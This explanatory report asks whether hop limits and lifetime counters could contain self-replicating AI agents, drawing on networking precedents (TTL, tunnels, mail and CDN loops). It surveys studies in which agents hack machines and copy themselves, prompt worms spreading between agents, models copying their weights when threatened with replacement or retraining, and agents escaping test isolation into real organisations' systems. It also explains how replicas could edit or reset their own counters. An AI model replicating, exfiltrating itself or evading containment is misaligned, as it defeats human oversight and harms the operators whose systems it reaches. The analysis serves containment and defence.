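# Hop limits and lifetime counters as containment for self-replicating AI agents

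## What are hop limits and lifetime counters, and what would they have to contain?

A hop limit is a number attached to data that a network forwards. Each forwarding lowers the number by one, and forwarding stops when it reaches zero. A lifetime counter similarly limits how long a copy of a program may run, or how many actions or further copies it may make. The internet has long used a hop limit, called "time to live" (TTL), to keep misdirected data from circulating forever.

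Engineers could put the same device on AI agents. An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, usually called a harness, that turns the model's output into actions such as running a command or sending a message. Such an agent can copy files to another machine and start a second agent there. If the second agent works and can copy itself again, it is a replica. The original and all its descendants form a lineage, and a replica's generation is the number of copying steps between it and the original. A counter is an attractive way to limit a lineage because it doesn't require judging what the agents are doing, only subtracting one and checking for zero. How well this works depends on which quantity the number limits and which machine does the subtracting.

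### The internet's counter

Data crosses the internet in packets, each with a header that contains the addresses of the sender and destination. Machines called routers pass a packet from one network to the next until it arrives. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981), which specifies this service, reserves eight bits of the header for the time to live (TTL), a number from 0 to 255. The sender sets the starting value. Each router subtracts at least one and discards the packet if the result is zero. *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers* (Baker, 1995) makes these steps mandatory for routers and also requires a router that discards a packet this way to normally send a "time exceeded" message back to the source.

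The starting value has to be large enough for ordinary traffic. The rules for internet hosts, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time-to-Live*, require a fixed value to cover the longest possible path and suggest about twice that length to leave room for growth. IANA's *Internet Protocol Version 4 (IPv4) Parameters*, the official registry of such values, lists 64 as the current recommendation.

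Suppose a provider has given a customer a block of addresses, and the customer uses only some of them. A packet bound for an unused address reaches the provider's router, A, with a TTL of 64. A sends all traffic for the block to the customer's router, B, so it lowers the TTL to 63 and forwards the packet there. B has no route to that address and by default sends such packets to the provider, so it lowers the TTL to 62 and returns the packet to A. A sends it back to B with a TTL of 61, and the cycle repeats. After the packet has crossed the link 63 times, B lowers the TTL from 1 to 0, discards the packet and reports this to the sender, without either router having to detect the loop.

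The counter guarantees that a looping packet eventually stops, but the starting value determines how much traffic it generates first. Bruns (2020) calculated in *Network Reconnaissance in IPv6-based Residential Broadband Networks* that, in a loop of this kind, a packet with the maximum starting value of 255 crosses the link more than a hundred times in each direction. A stream of such packets can therefore overload a link whose capacity is a hundred times the stream's own data rate.

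*Scanning the IPv6 Internet Using Subnet-Router Anycast Probing* (2025) found 141 million blocks of addresses that trigger loops like this. It also found that some faulty routers duplicate a looping packet as it goes round, so that in the worst cases a single request drew more than 250,000 replies. Nearly all of the amplification was below a factor of ten, but it happened even though the hop limit was working. A lower starting value reduces the amplification, but the field doesn't limit how many copies of a packet routers can make.

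Postel meant the TTL to count seconds. A router that needed less than a second still had to subtract one, so the number capped both the packet's age and the length of its path. Most router makers left the clock out. Baker "reluctantly" made the timing optional, because the vendors argued that it was hard to build and that nobody had documented any harm from leaving it out. He kept the subtraction compulsory, since without it a routing mistake could swamp the network with packets that never leave it. In *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification*, Deering and Hinden (2017) renamed the field Hop Limit. Each forwarding machine lowers it by one, and none is required to limit a packet's age. They remarked that few if any older systems had ever done so. A protocol that needs old packets to disappear after a certain time must have its own way of discarding them.

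A packet that reaches its destination with a hop limit of zero is still valid, and the destination should process it normally. The limit restricts only forwarding. By the same logic, a replica that arrives with no hops left may not copy itself again, but it can do everything else the original could.

### Depth, breadth, duration and total

A healthy network turns one packet into one packet at each step, so limiting the length of a packet's path also limits the traffic it causes. An agent that copies itself can have several children, so four quantities need to be considered separately. Depth is the number of generations. Breadth is the number of children each replica makes. Duration is how long a replica, or the whole lineage, keeps running. The total is the number of copies in the lineage, or the number of actions they take together.

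Here is a lineage with an original, O, and ten replicas:

```
O
├── A
│   ├── D
│   │   ├── G
│   │   │   └── J
│   │   └── H
│   └── E
├── B
│   └── F
│       └── I
└── C
```

A depth limit of two removes G, H, I and J and leaves six replicas, but it does not cap how many children each agent can have. O could make thirty, each of those could make thirty more, and all 930 replicas would be within the limit.

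If the limit is on breadth instead, and each agent may have only one child, the tree shrinks to the chain O, A, D, G, J. That chain can continue indefinitely, because J may also have a child, and so may each descendant. A limit of two children each removes only C.

If each replica can run for one day and does its copying in the first hour, the full tree will exist within hours. The lineage can also continue after any number of its members expire, because each child starts with a fresh day. A single expiry date inherited by all children would prevent this, but it would not limit how many copies they make before that date.

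A cap of ten on the total is stronger than the other three, since it also limits the lineage to ten generations and each replica to ten children. It doesn't limit duration, so the ten replicas may run for years and take any number of actions unless a second counter covers the actions. It is also the hardest cap to enforce. A replica can carry its own depth as a number, but H has no information about whether C has just made a copy, so someone has to keep count for the whole lineage. Combining a depth limit with a breadth limit caps the total without that shared count, but only loosely. Four generations with three children each would allow 120 replicas, while this tree has ten.

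Which quantity matters depends on the harm one fears. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026), a paper on agents that create further agents as they work, argues for looking beyond depth, because every additional agent with the authority to act is another opportunity for an irreversible failure. On that view, a shallow tree of 930 agents is much worse than a chain of ten, yet a hop limit of two would allow the tree and stop the chain.

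### Four kinds of spreading agent

A language model cannot copy itself unaided, because it normally cannot read its own weights, the file of learned numbers that it consists of. But, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, an agent with access to a file system can copy that file and start a new instance from it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents do this from machine to machine in a test network. The payload the agents copied consisted of the weights, the software that runs them, the harness and the prompt. The paper uses "hop" for one step from a machine to the next that ends with a new copy running. Such a hop requires a target that can store a large model and has the hardware to run it. Once the transfer is complete, the replica needs no outside service, so no company can switch it off by refusing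 its requests.

An agent can also replicate without copying the model it runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents like OpenClaw (an open-source harness that calls a language model for its reasoning), estimates that the text files distinguishing one such agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model take up roughly a terabyte. In the essay's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud service. The agent creates a server with her account, fetches the public program, adds its own files and starts the new instance. This is one hop, in which the copy's program, memory and instructions move to the new server while the model stays with its provider. The provider receives every request from every replica, so it is a natural place to put a counter, but the agent can avoid that counter by switching to a different provider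 or to an openly available model.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a mixed case, in which later copies of a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) could use a model running on a machine that an earlier copy had taken over. The hop then moves no weights, and no commercial provider sees the requests.

A self-replicating prompt is text that makes a language model act on it and pass it on to other models. Only the text has to move, because the receiving agent already has a model, a program and permissions. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) names two early demonstrations: Morris II, which spread through applications built on generative AI, and Prompt Infection, which passed directly from one model to another. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a single message started the process, and each affected agent then passed the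 text to every new agent it encountered. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes such prompts, which use the models they meet as their medium, from the worm it tested, in which an agent carries out the spreading and launches independent replicas. For a self-replicating prompt, a hop is one transfer of the text between agents, for instance by e-mail, and both agents may be on the same machine. How widely the text spreads depends on how many contacts the affected agent has.

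The last kind is runaway delegation, which involves no attack. Many agents can create helpers for parts of a task, and a helper may create helpers of its own. *LCM* (2026), a design for agents that manage long tasks, describes a failure in which an agent hands its entire task to a helper with an identical prompt, the helper does the same, and the chain continues without any of them doing the work. A hop here is one act of delegation and may never leave the computer. This kind most resembles a routing loop, because every participant follows its rules and the rules themselves cause the problem.

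Two remedies are in use. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), in which each helper has the same tools and the same power to create helpers as its parent, sets a depth limit, which is three by default. *LCM* instead requires each nested delegation to pass on strictly less than the whole task, so the chain must end with an agent doing the work, and no runaway delegation occurred in its evaluation. This rule doesn't cut off a long chain that is making progress, but it is harder to check than a counter, because deciding whether a task has really shrunk takes some judgement. Both rules limit only depth. The *LCM* rule exempts work split among parallel helpers, and a depth limit doesn't restrict how many helpers each agent may start.

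### Who keeps the count

Any counter needs something to store the number, lower it, and act when it reaches zero. For a packet, the sender writes the number in the header, and routers lower it and discard the packet at zero. Postel called the TTL a "self destruct time limit", which is slightly inaccurate because the packet is inert data and cannot destroy itself or rewrite its header between routers. An agent can read and edit files, including files about itself, so it may be able to change its own counter even if the number and the arithmetic are the same as in the internet's scheme.

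A limit is payload-enforced when the travelling agent itself keeps the count and obeys it. For example, one could write into its instructions that it belongs to generation two of four, that it must write "three" into any copy it makes, and that a copy in generation four must make no more. Such a limit can fail even if the agent doesn't resist it. In the longest unattended chain that Air and colleagues ran, each replica passed on the original prompt word for word, so a generation number in that prompt would have been the same on the fourth machine as on the first. The prompt contained no such number, and the experimenters stopped the run after three hops, with the last replica still able to continue.

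A limit is network-enforced when routers, hosts, gateways or hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) keep the count and apply the limit outside the agent's control. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes such a limit for agents that delegate work. Each session starts with a budget of six ceilings, including delegation depth, irreversible effects and computing cost. The surrounding infrastructure signs the budget and checks it before every action an agent proposes, and the ceilings can only go down as authority passes from agent to agent. An agent may know its ceilings but cannot negotiate them. The scheme assumes that every action passes through this infrastructure, but the actions of a copy on someone else's server may not.

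A limit written into a harness can be of either sort, depending on whether the agent can change it. The default depth of three in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, for example, is network-enforced if the harness runs on a host whose settings the agent cannot change. But in the experiments of Air and colleagues, the agent copied the harness along with the weights onto machines where the agent had administrator rights. A depth limit in that harness would have been copied too, and the replica could have edited it like any other file.

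## How well can AI agents copy themselves across networks today?

Agents can copy themselves across a test network if someone tells them to, supplies the tools and picks weak targets. There is much less evidence that they would do so unasked, and the latest accounts of real attacks describe no agent that has spread this way. Whether an agent was told to copy itself matters for containment, because someone who launches a replicating agent on purpose can leave out any counter that the agent itself is supposed to keep. An agent that starts copying itself unasked would still have whatever counter its developers gave it, at least at first.

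### Early tests handed over the target

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University announced that two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) could already copy themselves. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a blogger's notes on the paper, gives success rates of 50% for Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and 90% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B. In a March 2025 follow-up, the group tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could copy themselves. Air and colleagues point out that the agents in this work already had access to the place where the copy would run. The agents had to find, move and start their own files, but they didn't have to gain access to someone else's machine.

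The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) split replication into parts and tested each separately. Its RepliBench benchmark (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) covers obtaining resources, exfiltrating a model's weights, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it running there. The five models tested succeeded at many of the parts, but the researchers judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. In results for seven models, AISI found that agents did well at tasks such as dealing with cloud providers but struggled to install copies and keep access to them. Recursive Replication, a task in one of these weaker areas, tests whether a copy can make a further copy, and a hop limit would have to count these successive copies. AISI also warned that an agent that passed every part might still fail to carry out the full replication process. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark,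 found that difficulty retaining context and making decisions among several agents hindered persistent replication.

### Copying after a break-in

Air and colleagues, at the security lab Palisade Research, tested hacking and self-copying together in May 2026. In their main experiment, an agent started on one simulated machine and had to take control of another, which ran a web application with a single planted weakness, then install a model and a harness there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request, whether or not it could copy itself in turn. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

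| Model | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 (33%) |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year. These figures measure how well an agent can break into a prepared machine and set up a large model on it. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Only the Qwen agents copied the model they were running on. Refusals also affect the figures. GPT-5.4 succeeded 15% of the time when all 82 of its runs are counted.

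To test whether copies could keep replicating, the researchers saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had succeeded and set those copies against new targets. The copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) at the second hop and 6 of 94 (6%) at the third. The targets differed from hop to hop, so the falling rates don't show that replicas get worse with each generation. Taking the rates of 19%, 9% and 6% at face value, a lineage with one try at each hop would have about a one in a thousand chance of completing all three, but a replica that can keep trying has much better odds.

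The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete three hops, on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and didn't intervene again. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a hop. One completed chain shows that this is possible, but not how often other attempts would succeed.

Palisade also built a public simulator that uses the measured success rates and copying times to model a whole population of replicas. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours in this simulator. The population therefore doubled about every 53 minutes, which it can keep doing only because the simulator never runs out of targets. Palisade calls the figure of 13,000 an upper limit.

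Suitable targets would be much scarcer outside the experiment. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack, and that machine had no web application firewall or intrusion detection system. It also needed a GPU, the processor large models run on, with enough memory for the model, and about 119 gigabytes of disk space for the largest Qwen. Few machines on the open internet have that hardware, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are also reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck for replication in the wild.

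Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected the copying to look suspicious on a monitored company network because the files are so large. Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes while the typical company needs ten days to detect an intruder. The experts are probably right about ordinary office networks. But machines that can run a large model tend to be in places where people move models every day, and there Air and colleagues have the stronger argument.

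### A network of 33 weak machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, whose authors work mainly in Toronto and Cambridge, measured spread through a network instead of along a chain. Each of its 15 runs released one agent into a virtual company network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days. On average the agents identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and started working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The lineages reached an average of 5.1 generations, and two of them reached seven. (The paper equates the 23.1 machines with 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is their share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the agents had identified.)

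Only five of the 33 machines had a GPU. Copies on the others used a model running elsewhere, so most hops moved no weights and the shortage of suitable hardware mattered less than in Palisade's design. To simplify the main runs, the researchers ran the model for all copies on a pool of GPUs they provided. They acknowledge that spread in these runs may have been faster than an attacker with a single GPU machine could achieve. In a separate test, agents installed the model on a captured GPU machine and launched a replica there in 22 of 32 attempts.

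The researchers planted at least one exploitable weakness on every machine and installed no active defences. Both choices made it easier for agents to spread. On an ordinary network, an agent would have to find the few weak machines among many sound ones. If only one machine in ten had been weak, the same success rate per weak machine would have left copies on about two of the 33, and the agents would have had fewer machines from which to reach the rest.

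The missing defences matter because they let the agents fail without consequence and try again. A single attempt to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time, and different copies repeatedly tried the difficult ones. Five independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success about 94% of the time. The real attempts weren't independent, since about ten machines per run were never taken over during the week, but repetition clearly helped. On a monitored network, the first failure might have alerted someone who could block the agent or remove the copy that it came from.

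The researchers also wrote special tools for installing copies, because the agents made frequent errors at that step without help. With the tools, 88% of captured machines received a working copy. The agents sometimes rewrote their own code, so the researchers confirmed each copy by inspecting the machine instead of relying on the agents' logs.

Other choices lowered the results. The agents used a 2025 model that fits on one GPU, and the researchers gave them no features for hiding. The size of the network also limited the lineage. The number of copies rose roughly linearly at first, then flattened as the remaining machines proved harder to take over. The 20.4 copies and 5.1 generations therefore don't show how large or deep a lineage would become on a bigger network.

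### Cheap devices

Most devices on the internet can't run the models in these experiments. In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether smaller models could spread across consumer hardware instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test on eight simulated Android devices that the researchers deliberately left open. An agent running on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of more than a terabyte, completed the copying sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and reached seven in the other.

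GLM-5.2 did not copy itself in these trials. The devices couldn't hold it, so it stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The sequence depended on that server throughout, and the small models showed no ability to continue alone. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, stronger models also completed the whole sequence, in tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.

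Small models could do parts of the job. Qwen3.5-9B set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. On Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, however, Anthropic estimated that the model would take between 28 and 51 hours to set up one new copy. Tom's Hardware calculates that reaching two million devices, the size of a very large botnet, would take about 6,300 agent-years even at 28 hours per copy. Since copies work in parallel, the elapsed time could be much shorter. If every device set up one more every 28 hours, reaching two million would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days. This is not a forecast, because it assumes perfect success and endless targets, as Palisade's simulator nearly does, but it shows that slow copying is not enough to contain a lineage.

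Anthropic projects that a model of about 30 billion parameters could have the ability needed to copy itself across networks by the end of 2026. The projection extrapolates from past gains on an index of general AI capability, and a model that scores well on that index may not copy itself reliably on poor hardware.

### Text that spreads through other people's agents

A self-replicating prompt avoids the hardware problem because the receiving agent supplies the model. Researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, which they tested with ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA, Elgan reports in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. In the lab, e-mail assistants passed the prompt on to other assistants, leaked personal data and sent spam. The researchers did not test it on publicly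 available assistants, and Elgan reports that it had not appeared in the wild. Prompt Infection also dates from 2024.

Successors such as AgentWorm target agents that can do more than answer email. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* cites a 2026 analysis of "promptware", malicious prompts that work like conventional malware and move through applications, users, tools and an agent's stored memory.

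Relaying a prompt is easier than building a replica, and an affected agent's owner may be able to recover the agent by deleting the text. But prompts are in one way harder to contain with a counter, because they can spread faster. Palisade's agents needed most of an hour for each hop, so a person watching the counter could intervene between hops. A prompt needs only the time it takes one agent to read a message and send another, which is probably too short for a person to intervene.

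### Copying without being asked

In all the replication experiments above, researchers told the agents to copy themselves or to carry out parts of that task. Zhang and colleagues looked for less directed behaviour in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). They gave agents access to a cluster of machines running Kubernetes, standard software for managing many copies of a program, and put them under operational pressures such as a threat of termination. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models attempted to replicate. Starting extra copies of a program is ordinary on such a cluster, so some of these attempts may have been excessive use of a permitted tool rather than efforts to escape. They still matter for containment because surplus copies use up resources regardless of why they were made.

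Air and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2024 in which models tried to get their weights out. In one, frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when researchers told them they would be replaced. In the other, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to get its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Besides the weights, a replica needs hardware, a harness and a running server.

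AISI, by contrast, saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, even as the capability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The simplest explanation is that models try to copy themselves when a scenario gives them a strong reason, and rarely or never otherwise. This is something of a problem for lifetime counters, because an agent that can see its counter running down faces termination, one of the pressures Zhang and colleagues applied.

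### Outside the laboratory

By November 2026 attackers were using agents for whole stages of real intrusions. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts discovered a group of agents that found and exploited weaknesses with no human involved, which the analysts had not seen before. The agents worked from a server the attacker had set up, and the article doesn't describe them copying themselves onto victims' machines. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* cautions that Anthropic's device tests don't show that autonomous replication is happening in the real world.

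Google's analysts also described a trade in stolen access to AI models. In some cases thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in a day, and in one case a botnet made millions of requests in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the stolen credentials. Stolen accounts would give a lineage another way to get around a counter kept by a model's provider, since it could switch accounts whenever it reached a limit.

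Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. After finding a fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. In all four, the test instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation. Anthropic doesn't describe any of these break-ins as replication. The search is good evidence about the agents Anthropic ran, but it can't rule out replication elsewhere, because an open-weight model spreading between hacked servers would leave no transcript with any AI company.

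The real incident that most resembles a spreading AI is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test when its agents broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

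Participation in the attack spread from agent to agent, but the agents did not copy themselves. OpenAI had already started all 1,200 for its test, and they passed each other messages and files, not new working copies. In the terms used here, each was an original, at generation zero. A hop limit on copying would have allowed the whole attack, because no agent used up a hop. A cap on the messages they could exchange, or on their combined actions, would at least have counted activity that was part of the attack.

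## Why does the internet's own hop limit not stop a worm?

The time-to-live field in a packet's header limits how many routers that packet can cross. A worm reaches a new machine as the contents of packets, and once it runs there it sends new packets, each starting with a full count. The hop limit can therefore work correctly on every packet without limiting how far the worm spreads.

### Three infections in a row

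Suppose a replica on machine M0 copies itself to M1, the replica on M1 copies itself to M2, and the replica on M2 copies itself to M3. All four machines send their packets with the hop limit set to the recommended starting value of 64.

| Transfer | Routers crossed | TTL at departure | TTL on arrival | TTL if the count had carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 to M1 | 18 | 64 | 46 | 46 |
| M1 to M2 | 25 | 64 | 39 | 21 |
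| M2 to M3 | 23 | 64 | 41 | 0 at the 21st router |

The three transfers together cross 66 routers, more than a single packet starting at 64 could, because each transfer uses new packets. M0's packets end at M1, where the operating system removes their headers, including the remaining hop count of 46, and assembles the contents into files. When the replica on M1 begins to send, the operating system writes 64 into every new header, as it does for any other program, and the same would happen at every later transfer.

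An agent that carries its own model also needs many packets, each with a separate TTL. The largest Qwen model that Air and colleagues used is 119 gigabytes, which fills roughly 80 million packets of ordinary size.

An administrator might try to keep a worm nearby by giving all packets a low hop limit, say 5. This would limit how far each transfer could go but wouldn't contain the worm, because a replica four routers away can reach machines four routers further on. It would also cut ordinary users off from most of the internet. And a replica with administrator rights on its machine could set the limit back to 64.

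### Tunnels

A packet can get a fresh count without any infection by going through a tunnel. The machine at the tunnel's entrance wraps the whole packet inside another one, and the machine at the exit unwraps it. Virtual private networks commonly work this way. Routers along the tunnel lower only the outer packet's TTL. *The Generalized TTL Security Mechanism (GTSM)* (Gill, Heasley and colleagues, 2007) quotes the rules for wrapping one internet packet in another. The entrance lowers the inner TTL by one if it is forwarding the packet for another machine. The exit does not change the inner TTL while unwrapping, but lowers it by one if it then sends the packet onward.

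Suppose a packet reaches the entrance of a tunnel with a TTL of 3. The entrance lowers this to 2 and adds an outer header with a TTL of 64. Twenty routers along the tunnel lower the outer TTL to 44. The exit removes the outer header, lowers the inner TTL to 1 and forwards the packet. The packet has now crossed 22 machines, despite arriving with a TTL of 3, and can still be delivered to a machine directly connected to the exit.

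Operators can prevent this if they control both ends of the tunnel. MPLS, a technique for sending packets along preset paths, has a mode in which the entrance copies the packet's TTL into the outer label and the exit uses the remaining value, so the count continues through the tunnel. In MPLS's other main mode, the operator chooses the outer value, usually 255, and the inner one doesn't change inside the tunnel. Whoever runs the ends of a tunnel decides whether the count continues, and a worm that has taken over two machines can run both ends itself.

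### Counting the lines on an e-mail

The obvious fix is to attach the count to something that outlasts a packet, as e-mail has done for decades. Under the *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2008 version, edited by Klensin), a message may pass through several servers, and each adds a line beginning "Received" to the message's header. Each leg uses new packets with fresh TTLs, but the lines stay with the message. Microsoft's *Setting the Message Hop Count* describes how its mail server counts these lines and returns the message to the sender if there are too many.

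Mail software varies in how many lines it allows. SparkPost's *mail loop* gives a default of 20. O'Reilly's handbook on the mail server Sendmail gives a default of 25, recommends 50 or more, and notes that the mail standard of the time suggested 100. Choosing this limit involves the same trade-off as choosing a starting value for the TTL.

The hop count starts again whenever a server or program writes a new message. In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, an administrator complained that he couldn't detect loops by counting "Received" lines because bounced messages got new ones. Suter (2005), in *Detect mail loops in mimedefang ?*, replied that an undetectable loop was possible in theory but that Sendmail's maximum hop count was enough in practice.

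Counting "Received" lines is a reasonable way to stop accidental mail loops, in which badly configured servers usually pass the same message back and forth. It doesn't work for self-replicating prompts, because an e-mail assistant affected by such a prompt can copy the text into a new message. The new message has no "Received" lines, so the count starts again from zero. The text could pass through a thousand mailboxes without any one message crossing more than a handful of servers.

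### When one party removes the count

A content delivery network (CDN) is a company whose servers stand between a website and its visitors. The servers keep copies of pages and forward any request they can't answer to an address the website's owner chooses. The owner can choose an address at a second CDN, which may forward the request to a third, which may forward it back to the first. Each CDN forwards the request in new packets with a fresh TTL, so the TTL never stops the loop.

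Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested 16 CDNs for *Forwarding-Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks* (2016) and found that customers could create loops of some kind through all of them. Nine of the companies already defended against loops using extra lines in the request's header. Akamai and Tencent wrote a hop count there, apparently with maximums of 12 and 6 respectively. The others looked for marks that their own servers had left on an earlier pass. These defences worked while a request stayed within one company. But most companies had invented their own header, and some CDNs overwrote headers that others depended on. One CDN let its customers delete any header.

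The researchers sent a single request around a loop of three CDNs, including that one, and their own server, which delayed each pass by 0.6 seconds to limit the load. The request circled for more than five hours and passed their server 17,266 times. No counter stopped it. The researchers concluded from the error messages that the loop ended because a connection between two of the machines had failed.

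Removing headers also disabled an unintended limit on loops. Most CDNs add text to the header each time they forward a request, and all of them reject a request whose header is too large, so a looping request normally grows until a server rejects it. In a test on a single machine with ordinary web-server software, a request looped 511 times in about a tenth of a second before it was rejected. With the size limit off, it looped 28,231 times in five seconds and stopped only because the machine had run out of ports for new connections.

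Baidu told Chen and colleagues that it had already seen a few such loops in real traffic and had added a header to detect them, without foreseeing that another CDN might undo it. Several companies favoured a shared header, and engineers at Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare specified one, called CDN-Loop, in *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019). Each CDN adds its own name to the header before forwarding a request. If a CDN finds its name already there, the request has come back. CDNs must not let customers change or remove the header.

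Suppose a request loops through CDNs A, B and C. A and B each add their name to the header, but C deletes the header. The request returns to A without A's name, so A treats it as new and sends it round again. The loop never ends, even though A and B have followed the standard in full. Ludin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, writing that a CDN which lets customers remove the header endangers both the CDNs that use the header and those that don't. They also warn that a CDN cannot trust the header's contents, because any client can write it. Signatures, which they mention as an option but don't define, could expose a forged name but couldn't restore a deleted one.

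A loop counter still works when one participant fails to update it, as long as another does and none erases or resets it. If C had forwarded the header without adding its own name, A would still have found "A" and stopped the request. Likewise, if one of two routers in a loop fails to subtract from the TTL, the other still brings it to zero, after about twice as many crossings. But if one of them resets the TTL to 64 on every pass, the packet circulates forever.

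A worm's lineage can spread from machine to machine without returning to an honest one, so a list of names like CDN-Loop's might never contain a repeat. A number with a maximum, like Akamai's, would still apply to a path that never loops back, but only if the machines along the path lowered it, and the worm has taken over those machines.

### Loops in which nothing is forwarded

*Loopy Hell(ow)* (Pan, Ascheman and Rossow, 2024) studies loops in which, unlike those above, no recognisable packet, message or request goes round. Some servers respond to an error message with another error message, so two of them can keep exchanging errors with no natural end. The hop limit does not stop them because every reply is a new packet with a fresh TTL. An attacker can start the loop with one packet that has a false return address, without controlling either server.

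The researchers first sent harmless test messages to servers across the internet and recorded the kinds of reply each gave. They then worked out which pairs of servers would keep answering each other, and checked sample pairs by relaying messages between the two servers. They estimated that about 296,000 servers could take part, in billions of possible pairs. These servers used protocols including DNS, which looks up internet addresses, and NTP, which sets computers' clocks.

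For safety, the relay cut off each exchange once it exceeded 25 packets, so the experiment showed only that the loops start and continue for a while. The claim that they would continue indefinitely is an inference from how the servers behave. This inference is reasonable for NTP, where 95% of the sampled exchanges exceeded 25 packets. Only 70% did for DNS, partly because some servers had become unreachable and others limited how often they would reply. CISPA's *Loop DoS* (2024), a statement from the researchers' institute, reported no known attacks of this kind when the work came out.

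A hop count could work here only if each server copied the number from the message it received into its reply and lowered it. The two servers may not share a format for this number. In a laboratory test, Pan and colleagues got a DNS server into an endless exchange with a server for TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol. Each server treated the other's error message as malformed and replied with an error of its own. Neither could have interpreted a count written in the other's format. Agents that can switch between e-mail, chat and shared files pose the same problem, because a limit on one channel does not count what arrived through another.

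The best fix the researchers propose is for servers to stay silent when they receive an error, which requires no counter. They say the standards for DNS, NTP and TFTP already advise this, and that the loops exist because many servers don't comply. Limiting how often a server replies can slow or end a loop, but an attacker can restart it with one more packet.

### A count that the sender can't fake

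The TTL does provide security in one setting, where its value is evidence of how far a packet has travelled. Neighbouring routers exchange messages about which routes to use, and an attacker elsewhere on the internet could overload a router's processor by sending it forged ones. The Generalized TTL Security Mechanism, which Gill and colleagues standardised, guards against this. The routers send these messages with a TTL of 255, the field's maximum, and treat any that arrive with a lower value as dangerous.

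An attacker three routers away can write 255 into a forged packet, but it arrives with 252. To arrive with 255, it would have to start at 258, which doesn't fit in eight bits. The rule works only when the required value is the maximum. If the receiving router expected 250, the attacker could start at 253 and pass. The number is good evidence because the sender can't stop the routers in between from lowering it.

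The check depends on routers not resetting the TTL to 255, as Gill and colleagues point out. An insecure tunnel that ended at the receiving router would also defeat it, because the tunnel would deliver the inner packet with its TTL unchanged. Nor does the check protect against a neighbour that an attacker has taken over. A replica running on that neighbour sends packets with a TTL of 255, and they arrive at 255 because they come from an adjacent machine. The check shows how far a packet has travelled, but it doesn't show how many machines the program that sent it has been through.

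### Two conditions for a hop limit

A hop limit can contain something that spreads only if the count stays with it through every change of packet, message and machine. Every machine that passes it on must also lower the count and stop forwarding when the count reaches zero.

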